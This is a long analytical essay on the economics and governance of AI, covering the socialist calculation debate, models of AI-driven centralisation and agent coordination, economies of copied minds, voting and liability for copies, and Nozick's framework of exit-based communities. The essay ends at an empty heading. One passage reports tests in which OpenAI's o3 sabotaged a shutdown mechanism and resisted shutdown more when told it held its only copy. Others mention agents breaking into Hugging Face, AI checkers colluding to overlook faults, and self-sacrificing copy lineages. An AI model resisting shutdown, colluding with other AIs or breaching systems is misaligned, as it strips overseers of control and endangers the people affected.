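In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not use its resources efficiently. Suppose a planner can build a bridge with 500 tonnes of steel, or with 300 tonnes and 2,000 extra days of work. To choose, the planner has to know what steel is worth compared with labour. But if the state owns every mine, mill and machine, nobody trades them, and Mises thought no genuine prices for them could form.

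The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Managers of state factories would take these prices as given. If they ordered 120 tonnes of steel at a price of 10 and the mills supplied only 100, the board would raise the price until orders matched supply.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no planning board could gather the facts it needed. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which truck is about to leave half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. Some of it is tacit, which means people use it but can't put it into words. Markets use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and buyers everywhere use less of it without having to know why.

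*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a restatement of Hayek's argument, stresses that the knowledge a planner needs is dispersed by nature, not just hard to collect. A faster computer would therefore not be enough to answer Hayek, because an AI planner would also have to obtain that knowledge while it was still useful.

### Who should own the cafés?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models what happens if AI can do this. Its example is a chain with a headquarters and two cafés, each with a local manager. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Headquarters and the two managers then make efforts that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. People try harder if they keep more of what their effort adds, so ownership affects how much the chain produces.

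Headquarters and the two managers divide the income by the Shapley value. Each receives the average of what they would add by joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time. The managers can work together only through headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters works alone.

Two numbers describe the business. The gain from joint direction, λ (lambda), is how many times more value a person's effort adds when two cafés are under joint control instead of one. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of that value a manager could add without headquarters. Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $60 when the manager works with headquarters and has one café. If α is 0.2, the same hour could add $12 without headquarters.

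| When the manager joins | Share of orders | Manager owns the café | Headquarters owns both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before headquarters | 1/2 | $12 | Nothing |
| Straight after headquarters, before the other manager | 1/6 | $60 | $60 × λ |
| Last | 1/3 | Same in both cases | Same in both cases |

If we leave out the last row, the manager gets 12/2 + 60/6 = $16 for the extra hour as an owner, and $10 × λ if headquarters owns both cafés. Central ownership therefore gives the managers more reason to work if λ is above 1.6, and it always gives headquarters more reason to work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first proposition is that central ownership is sure to produce more if λ is above 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 here.

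This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is 1.4, the managers get $14 instead of $16 and make less effort under central ownership, but headquarters makes more effort. If headquarters' effort matters enough, central ownership is still better.

The second proposition covers Hayek's case, in which a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. Each café is useless without its own manager, so owning the second café adds nothing to what headquarters can do with the first manager. That manager gets $10 for the extra hour under central ownership, instead of $16 under local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

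AI can turn such knowledge into something headquarters can own, so the first proposition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe systems that read old records, learn experts' habits from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns that no person knew. A shopkeeper might once have known best which customers always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales data.

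AI could also give every café the expertise of headquarters, and the managers may then need headquarters less. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise the threshold for λ from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could favour local owners this way, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where decisions depend heavily on one another.

### How many units the centre can handle

Headquarters may obtain all the knowledge and still be unable to use it. The third proposition therefore assumes *N* similar units, of which the centre can process only *K*. Central ownership is sure to be better if

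λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten units and an α of 0.2, the thresholds are:

| Units the centre can process | λ above which central ownership is sure to be better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.44 |
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

Doubling the centre's capacity halves the threshold. This condition too is sufficient but not necessary, so local ownership is not necessarily better when λ is 2 and the centre processes five units. The formula also sets a high threshold for a centre that owns more cafés than it can process, because it assumes that the managers of the unprocessed cafés gain nothing from their partnership with the centre. If they gained as much as independent owners do, the threshold for five units out of ten would fall from 2.49 to 1.49.

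Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no estimates of λ or α for real industries, so their model shows the direction of AI's effect but not its size. The model also treats knowledge as either transferable or not, and leaves out the possibility that people lie about what they know.

### Evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system to tell each shop when to bake, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger,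 more in sales than in staff.

These trends fit the model, but mergers and weaker competition policy could also have produced some of them, and most began long before modern AI. A firm's large market share doesn't show that its head office makes the decisions.

Some socialists think such companies show that planning can work. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that Walmart already plans on the scale of a national economy, and that a democratic society could use the same methods for other ends. The writer Evgeny Morozov argued in the same year that digital feedback could coordinate people without relying on prices. But Walmart buys goods, land and labour at market prices, and if it plans badly, its customers can go elsewhere. Its success shows that planning can work on a large scale, but not how a planner would calculate with no market outside,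 which was Mises's question.

### What might keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that work against centralisation:

- **Delay.** A rover on Mars cannot wait minutes for instructions from Earth, and trading programs and military drones may have only milliseconds.
- **Incomplete contracts.** Even AI agents cannot plan for every event, so someone on the spot may need the authority to act.
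- **Rare cases.** Systems that learn from past data can fail where there is little of it, as with unusual diseases.
- **Law.** Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can stop companies from pooling data, and licensing rules may require a human pilot or doctor.
- **Human preference.** People may want a human judge or therapist even if a machine would do the job as well.

They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy, though local decisions may regain their value in turbulent periods. Delay need not prevent central ownership, because a company can put a copy of its AI in every café, where it can react at once while headquarters keeps the property and sets the goals. Law and human preference are stronger obstacles, because better technology doesn't remove them.

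### Why a planner could still fail

Planning a whole economy is harder than running a chain of cafés. The people who supply the planner's information often have a reason to distort it. Suppose a factory can make 120 machines a year, and its manager earns a bonus for beating a target based on the capacity they report. A manager who reports 100 can easily collect the bonus. Households have a similar reason to exaggerate their needs if the planner distributes goods according to need.

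AI could reduce this problem by measuring things instead of asking managers about them. Sensors can count finished machines, and AI managers might have no careers to protect. But sensors cannot record an improvement that a manager thought of but kept quiet about. AI managers might also have goals that differ from the planner's.

The planner may also need facts that don't exist yet. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1982 that people form their preferences partly as they choose. Someone deciding between a flat near work and a cheaper one by the sea may not know which they prefer until they have seen both and have to pay. Data on past purchases shows what people chose from the options they had, which is poor evidence about new ones. A planner could offer new options and watch what people chose, but if people had to give up something to get them, the planner would be running a kind of market.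 *Photons = Tokens* (2026) makes the related point that in investment and research, somebody still has to judge which questions are worth asking, even when there is abundant computing power to help answer them.

Another difficulty is that the economy may become more complex as planners improve. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. With 1,000 products, about 500,000 pairs might affect each other, and with 2,000, about two million. If the planner's capacity doubles along with the number of products, the share of pairs it can examine halves. This overstates the difficulty, because most pairs hardly matter. The argument is also strongest if private firms have AI too and keep inventing things. A planner who controlled all the AI could slow the growth of complexity, but only by slowing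 innovation.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) claims a stricter limit. It puts Mises's theory of purposeful action into formal logic and argues that no algorithm can determine, for every economy and every goal, whether some allocation of resources achieves that goal. This claim is much weaker than the claim that planning must fail, because a planner only needs a good plan for one economy. Similarly, no program can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers often prove that a particular program will. Markets don't solve the general problem either.

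Simulations have not settled whether central planning can outperform markets. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) simulated a planner that tracked what each industry needed from the others and put essential goods first. The planner did better than firms following either of two simple rules, but it had information on every sector, and the rules left out much of what real firms do. The paper therefore concludes that its result doesn't refute the knowledge problem, though it does show that the size of the calculation is no longer a sufficient reason to dismiss planning. A fairer test would give the planner and the firms equally capable AI and let the participants lie.

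### The coordination threshold

Firms are small planned economies. In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their employees spend more time in meetings, lose details when they hand over work, and pursue their own aims.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, ask how this would change if AI agents staffed the firm. They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is how well agents work together as their number grows. In their main example, the output per worker of a firm with *m* workers is

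*L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1).

*L* is the team's competence and *c* is its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last term combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the effort of attending to them all. As the firm grows, this term shrinks if *c* is below 1 and rises if *c* is above 1. When *c* is below 1, output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers.

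| Coordination | Best size of firm | Output per worker at that size, if *L* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (average human in the example) | 7 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising with size |

The formula for the best firm size doesn't include competence. If AI agents became ten times as skilled but no better at working together, each would produce ten times as much, but the best size would still be about seven agents. Imas and colleagues think this helps explain why AI that outperforms experts on tests has so far had little effect on the economy.

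If coordination exceeds 1, a larger firm always has lower costs than a smaller one. In a very large market, a single AI-only firm ends up producing almost all the output. Small markets can still support human firms, because there is too little demand to make a huge firm worthwhile. The example has fourteen people. Twelve specialise in coding or writing, and the other two are coordinators, who are weak at both but good at helping others work together.

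| AI's abilities | AI-only firms | What the people do |
|---|---|---|
| About as good as the average person working alone | About seven copies each | All keep working, at lower wages |
| Better than everyone at tasks, but no better at coordination | About seven copies each | Specialists serve a small market; coordinators work with AI and earn more than the specialists |
| Coordination above 1, with modest skills | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists serve the small market; some coordinators lose their jobs |
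| Better than everyone at both, with coordination above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists serve the small market; coordinators lose their jobs |

The change at the threshold is less abrupt than it looks in the table. At a coordination of 1.05, doubling a firm's size raises output per copy by only about 3.5 per cent. Regulation, or the risk of a fault that disables every copy at once, could easily outweigh that gain. Imas and colleagues also mention competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts. They say their scenarios are not forecasts and concede that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, but their general result about concentration doesn't depend on it.

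The economy could also change suddenly before coordination passes 1. In another version, where people can earn more outside these firms, AI-only firms undercut human ones once coordination reaches about 0.85. All twelve specialists then lose their jobs, long before one firm dominates. Wages may change even earlier. In the first row of the table, specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 although nobody is out of work, and Imas expects AI to affect wages before it changes employment or market structure.

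Present AI agents seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of language-model agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. In another study, adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Newer models may do better, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exchanged about 70,000 messages, but they organised around false beliefs about how their work would be graded, rather than to do the work itself.

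Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw a different conclusion from similar findings. They reason that if one strong agent often beats a team, decisions may become more centralised because a single agent can make them. Both conclusions can be right, because a single agent doesn't have to coordinate with other agents but can do only so much at once, and a firm that needs many agents still depends on how well they work together. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence.

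### Inside an AI-run firm

Copies of one model could avoid several problems that limit human firms. They can share complete working files instead of summaries, and they have no careers to protect as long as they own nothing. A firm of copies might therefore need fewer layers of management. But some knowledge would remain local. One commenter on *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* pointed out that a copy with access to a company's internal documents knows things that other copies don't. If no copy can take in everything at once, the firm still has to decide which copies read what.

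Identical copies also have identical weaknesses. In an example from Imas and colleagues, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the reverse scores. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low, so each person alone has a competence of 1.8. Together they average 5 for each skill, which gives them a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 for both skills would be more competent than either person but less competent than the pair, and adding more copies of it would not raise its score. A successful AI firm might therefore combine different models, much as human firms combine people with different skills.

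Such a firm might even operate internally as a market. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Qu and colleagues built a system in which AI agents bid for the chance to act, pay one another and survive or disappear according to how well they do, with no central manager. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the agents gradually specialised as they worked on problems in fields such as mathematics, finance and hardware design. Such payments can help measure contributions, which Ouchi thought nobody could do in a steel mill. If an agent pays 4 to take over a half-finished proof and another pays 6 to continue it, the difference is a rough measure of what the first agent added. So prices may be useful even when one company owns all the agents and wants them to pursue a single goal.

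A firm may also be unable to grow beyond what the people responsible for it can check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so human checking becomes the main limit on growth. If a person can check 20 pieces of work a day and the firm has to check one piece in ten, it can produce only 200 pieces a day for each checker, however cheap the AI becomes. A firm that checked less could grow faster, but it might accumulate faulty work that looks sound. AI checkers could raise the limit if they don't share the faults of the agents they check or agree to overlook those faults.

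## Societies in which members can be copied

A company that owns ten thousand copies of an AI model decides what each copy may do and keeps what they earn. If the copies are members of a society in their own right, the society needs rules on whether a new copy owns anything, whether it takes on its source's debts, who pays for the harm it does and whether it has a vote.

### One copy under three sets of rules

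Gurney and Morstatter's copying simulation shows how much the answers can vary. In it, 16 route planners and their 16 exact copies do the same work under three sets of rules. Eight customers set the payment aside in advance, and their 64 tasks have to share four computing slots, so computing time is scarce but skill is not.

| | New supplier | Licensed capacity | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill? | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
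| Who owes the work? | Whoever takes the task | A temporary worker that exists for one task | The whole lineage jointly |
| Who receives the payment? | Whoever does the work | The original provider | The member that does the work |
| What else does the copy take over? | Nothing | Nothing | Its source's standing commitments, but not its money |
| Participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary workers without accounts | 40 |

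Nobody could have told from the computers' activity alone which rules were in force. But the rules on shared duties and inherited money never affected anyone, because no task failed and every founder started with an empty account. The runs provide no evidence about efficiency, incentives or equilibrium.

The choice of rules would matter when a provider could not pay its debts. Suppose a provider owes a customer $100 and has only $20. Under the first set of rules, it could make a copy, send all new business to the copy and leave the customer with $20. Under the second, the provider still collects whatever the copied skill earns, so the customer can wait to be repaid from that income. Under the third, if the debt counts as a standing commitment, the customer can also seek payment from the copy, which then starts out with a debt and no money.

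### Clans of copied minds

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of an economy of copies. An "em" is a brain emulation, a computer model of one person's brain that has that person's skills and habits. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to copy and can run at different speeds, but that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them.

All the copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that each might have billions or trillions of members. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families or an identical twin. The clan can therefore borrow money, accept liability and negotiate pay for its members, and it discourages them from arguing or competing with each other.

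Most ems in *The Age of Em* are temporary. A copy might start work in the morning, finish one task and then end or retire. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the clan loses whatever the copy learned. He also expects clans to cause trouble for everyone else through nepotism and shifting coalitions that dominate the politics of firms and cities.

### Why wages fall, and who could stop it

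In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said that the wage for each type of job must fall to the cost of running an em, plus the cost of training it divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete. If running an em costs $1 a day and training costs the equivalent of $100 a day over its working life, a single em has to earn $101 a day to cover its costs. Each copy has to earn $2 a day if there are 100 copies, and $1.01 if there are 10,000.

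Demand determines how many copies find work. Leaving training aside, suppose a copy costs $1 a day and the daily wage is $101 minus one cent for every copy at work. If anyone may make copies, copying continues until there are 10,000 copies and the wage has fallen to $1. The result changes if rival lineages control copying and each chooses the number of copies that earns it the most, given what the others do.

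| Who controls copying | Copies at work | Daily wage | Daily surplus per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 | $1 | $0 |
| Ten lineages | 9,091 | $10 | $9 |
| Two lineages | 6,667 | $34 | $33 |
| One lineage | 5,000 | $51 | $50 |

The two middle rows assume that lineages don't undercut one another on pay. If they do, and have enough hardware, two competitors are enough to push the wage down to about $1, as in Hanson's formula.

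A lineage in the last row has to restrain its own members. A member that secretly made an extra copy would gain about $50 a day, while each of the others would lose one cent. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected in a comment that many copies would accept a cent less if the alternative was not to exist, and that contracts within a clan do not enforce themselves. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a possible answer. Copies with the same stable values could limit their numbers without any contract and spend the profit on a common project.

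A shortage of hardware would not help the copies either. If there were computers for only 4,000 copies, the wage would be $61, but lineages would bid against one another for computers until the rent was also $61, so the surplus would go to the computers' owners.

Governments could limit copying or set a minimum wage. Hanson thinks that strong global limits would work but would require surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman argues that a country imposing limits alone would soon fall far behind unregulated rivals, because an economy of emulations might double in size within weeks. Without such limits, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Emulations would be poor in that sense, but would not go hungry, and comfortable virtual surroundings would cost them little.

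Bryan Caplan accepts much of the wage argument. On Econlib, he calls the Malthusian model, in which population grows until wages reach subsistence, a "colossal failure" for biological humans but thinks it would finally apply to minds that people can copy like software. He objects that Hanson often expects ems to behave as humans do, even though only a tiny, carefully chosen group of humans would be copied. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan argues that employers would choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little private life, so most of the social detail in Hanson's account would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

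Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. That now looks wrong, since AI models already do much skilled computer work and nobody has emulated a human brain. The trust within clans was inferred from human psychology and may not extend to these models. The wage argument still applies, because it depends only on cheap copying and competition. Closed models currently belong in one of the lower rows of the table, because their developers control how many copies run. Models that anyone can download are closer to the first row. In either case, the earnings go to the people who own or use the copies.

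### Votes and public money

If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. A lineage that began with one member and doubled every day would outnumber 100 million other voters in 27 days.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. If an agent made 999 copies, it and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would give the group no extra voting power. This is reasonable while the copies want the same things, but after twenty years in different jobs they might disagree as much as human siblings do, and a thousand distinct citizens would then share one vote.

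Giving each lineage one vote also would not stop someone from creating many different minds with the same loyalties. A political party could train a million models, none of them a copy of another, that all supported its candidate. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) therefore conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would also allow the law to give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds, even if both had the same moral status, because this would remove a reason to make the copies.

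Hanson considers weighting votes by speed, so that an em running a thousand times as fast as another has a thousand times the voting power. Since the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, a lineage with a fixed budget would have the same number of votes whether it ran one fast em or a thousand slow ones. This removes the advantage of copying but makes votes proportional to spending on computers. Hanson notes that it also requires intrusive monitoring of how fast each em runs.

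Copying can also dilute public payments. Suppose a country divides a fixed $20 billion a year among a million residents, who get $20,000 each. If copying adds 99 million residents, the payment falls to $200, which might keep a copy running but would not feed a human. Shulman and Bostrom mention reproduction quotas, or requiring a bond that covers a new mind's needs. A bond of $4,000 invested at 5 per cent would pay a copy $200 a year without drawing on the public fund. But a rich lineage could afford many bonds, so this rule would not stop it from using copies to win elections.

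Shulman and Bostrom test whether such limits are fair by asking what we would accept for humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would probably restrict its use. The forum post *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* finds their later list of proposals too conservative and too human-centred. It likens the list to an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which the Declaration's basic concepts no longer apply. The criticism is strongest for agents that can merge as well as copy themselves, because giving each lineage a vote assumes that every agent belongs to exactly one lineage.

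### Which AI did it?

Courts face the same problem of counting when an AI agent does harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that made the decision. The paper argues that the law will need both, because the people who use AI agents often cannot predict or watch everything the agents do. Penalties for those people alone would do little to deter the agents, just as an employee with private motives would have little to fear if only employers were liable for crimes by their staff.

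Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame when either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty her property before a court can seize it. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both, as if they were one agent.

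The same reasoning applies to copies. Suppose a fraud brings a lineage of copies $1,000 that no court can recover, and the courts catch half of such frauds. If they can take only the $100 that the guilty copy holds, the lineage still expects to gain $950. Deleting the copy makes little difference, because the lineage can make another. A $3,000 fine on the lineage's common funds turns the expected gain into an expected loss of $500. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties for groups of self-sacrificing minds may have to target the group's goals or whoever created the minds.

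Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits, and a public register would name its owners. A managing AI would use a secret digital key to issue limited permissions, which might let one copy spend up to $100 and another only read network settings. The law would treat anything done with a valid permission as the company's act, so a court would not have to decide whether seventeen copies were one agent or seventeen. Gurney and Morstatter observe that this is the opposite of their successor rule, which would recognise each copy as a new participant instead of placing the copies inside a stable company.

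The key identifies the company, but it doesn't guarantee that the AIs inside share a goal. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to produce a shared goal. AIs need money and computing time for almost any goal, so a managing AI has reason to give permissions only to agents it trusts. They predict that companies that trust the wrong agents will lose their resources and fail, and that the survivors will behave like single agents that respond to fines. There is no record yet to test this prediction. Human companies can survive long internal conflicts, and a badly run A-corp could do a lot of damage before it failed.

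Another weak point is that Arbel and colleagues would, at least at first, limit owners' losses to what they had invested. If the company in the fraud example held only $500, its expected loss would be $250 and the fraud would still be worth $750. They point out that courts can already pursue the owners of companies with too little capital, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. An AI might also set up a separate company for every copy, which would recreate the original problem. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage this, but whether they would depends largely on how high the requirements are.

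Other legal scholars object to the whole approach. Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp's human owner would have money at stake but might know little about what the company does. Legislators may soon have to choose between these views. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents.

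### Why copies might cooperate

Whether a lineage behaves as one agent depends partly on the kind of goal its members have. Philosophers call a goal indexical if it refers to whoever has it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it, and a copy that wants a high score for itself is not satisfied when another copy gets one. A goal such as curing malaria is not indexical, so all the copies want the same result and have no reason to compete over who achieves it.

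Copies with selfish goals might still cooperate because they decide alike. In the prisoner's dilemma that the readable programs played, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two exact copies that receive the same information and use no randomness will make the same move, so they can only get 3 each or 1 each. A copy that understands this has a reason to cooperate.

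Near-copies can also do better by cooperating if they are similar enough. Let *q* be the probability that the other player makes the same move as you, whichever move you choose. Cooperating then yields 3*q* on average, and defecting yields *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Neither player has to read the other's program or threaten punishment.

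This argument works only for agents that treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. Many decision theorists reject that step. They reason that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two copies that reason this way will still make the same choice, but both will defect.

Acting alike can be a disadvantage for copies. If two copies must divide two jobs and reason identically, both will choose the same job unless they have different labels or can toss a coin. In a sale, one copy is the buyer and the other the seller, so the same reasoning leads them to different moves, and knowing that they think alike does little to predict the price they will agree on. Copies with different instructions or memories may also be less alike than they assume, and an outsider that imitates a copy could exploit those that trust it.

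Copies may become less alike as they learn. A copy that helps another remembers what it gave up but never experiences the benefit, so ordinary learning could gradually make it less generous. As a remedy, Shulman suggests that copies accept deletion after a short time, before their values change, and that fresh copies of the same saved mind replace them. Some people might agree to this. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

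There is a little evidence on how today's models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies. The models may instead have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt, and the tests did not measure whether copies would make sacrifices for one another.

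A lineage whose members would sacrifice themselves could be dangerous to its neighbours. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy its rival by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own members in the retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for self-interested individuals, but a lineage that regards its members as replaceable could run new copies on captured hardware, so a threat that deters a human state might not deter it. The same willingness to sacrifice could help rivals keep a treaty, since each side could contribute copies to a joint inspection team that returned to an earlier saved state after each report.

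## Many communities with a right to leave

People who disagree about whether copies should vote or own property could live in separate communities, each with its own rules, and members who disliked their community's rules could move. Philosophers and economists worked out versions of this idea for humans decades ago.

### Imagined worlds and real towns

The last part of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts with a thought experiment in which everyone can create a world by imagining it, and the people in that world can leave for any world they imagine themselves. Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone may leave, and an "east-berlin" if some may not. An association is stable if no member can imagine another lasting one they would rather join.

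An association run by a tyrant would not be stable, because the other members would do better without the tyrant. For example, suppose ten people produce 100 together and any nine of them could produce 90. The nine will not let the tenth take more than 10. Other associations would gain just as much from the tenth member and would offer up to 10, so the tenth need not accept less. Nozick concedes that he has not proved that stable associations exist. If a community of *n* people produced *n*² and shared it equally, each would get *n*, and people would keep leaving for larger communities.

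The real-world counterpart is a framework in which people found, join and leave communities. A community can be much stricter than the framework. A kibbutz, for example, may refuse to let members opt out of sharing. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and protects the right to leave.

In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) bases a free society on freedom of association. He compares such a society to a group of islands, with competing and overlapping jurisdictions instead of a hierarchy of authorities.

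The economist Charles Tiebout applied a similar idea to towns in 1956. Suppose two towns have 100 residents each. In each town, half the residents value a park at $300 a year and half at $50, and a park costs each resident $150. If both towns build one, the total gain is $5,000 a year. If everyone who values a park at $300 moves to one town and only that town builds one, the gain is $15,000. Tiebout assumed that people know what each town offers, can move without losing income, and are unaffected by what other towns do.

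Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) contrasted leaving ("exit") with complaining, voting or organising for change ("voice"). Exit can weaken voice. For example, when Nigerian firms switched from the railways to lorries, the railways lost their most demanding customers. Public money covered the lost income, so managers had little reason to improve the service.

### Testing the argument

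The case for such a framework has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will go on disagreeing about what makes a good life.
2. Nobody may impose an answer on everyone else.
3. Rulers treat members better if the members can leave.
4. Society should therefore protect the right to leave above all else.

Nozick supports the first premise by asking which single society would suit Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso and Emma Goldman. But people might disagree less as they learn more. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill says the result could be anything from wide agreement to eight billion different views. Nozick argues that even if one society were best for everyone, people would be more likely to find it by trying many and abandoning the bad ones than by following a blueprint. However, this process favours communities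 that people want to stay in, and these may still treat outsiders badly.

The second premise is hard to defend when applied to the framework itself. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that people can choose their association but not the "meta-association" that contains it. Bader defends the framework because everyone's wishes about their own community can be fulfilled together, while wishes about other people's communities conflict. Even people who want to force their way of life on the world can live by it themselves. But some people want to intervene in other communities to protect victims. If someone thinks the neighbours are torturing digital minds, forbidding them to help means taking a position on whose suffering counts.

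The third premise holds only if leaving is affordable. If a move costs $30,000 and people expect to benefit from it for ten years, a ruler can take almost $3,000 a year more than the neighbouring community does before anyone leaves. Bader therefore warns that a community may be stable because moving is expensive, not because its members think it is the best. Someone who leaves can lose everything they have worked for. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court denied expelled members of a Hutterite colony a share of its communal property.

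The right to leave restrains rulers only if they lose something when people go. In Nozick's model, communities compete for members because members contribute. A ruler whose income comes from machines may be glad to see people leave, and other communities may have no reason to take them in.

The right to leave is of little use to people who have nowhere to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exit and the right to exclude as separate rights, and they can conflict. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a town where the white residents shun a minority family and any white person who refuses to join in. Everyone is only exercising their freedom of association, yet the result resembles apartheid and can sustain itself. Nozick thought a unanimous boycott would collapse because somebody would always gain by breaking it. That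 may be true of humans, but AI agents that can read each other's programs could commit to dealing only with agents that keep up the boycott.

A system of many communities needs more than a ban on keeping members by force. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, object that Kukathas protects people from coercion when they leave but does not ensure that they are able to leave. Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) makes a similar argument about women, since many groups give girls less schooling and marry them early, which can make it harder for them to leave. Members also need a say in how their community is run, because it can change after they have spent a lifetime there. Nozick proposes a contract that would compensate members for such changes, and they could use the money to pay for leaving.

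Nozick would let people sell themselves into slavery, so he puts consent above the right to leave. This choice has larger consequences when agents can be copied. If an agent signs away its right to leave and then makes a thousand copies of itself, a society that enforces the contract against the copies stops a thousand minds from leaving even though they never signed it.

### What advanced AI would add and threaten

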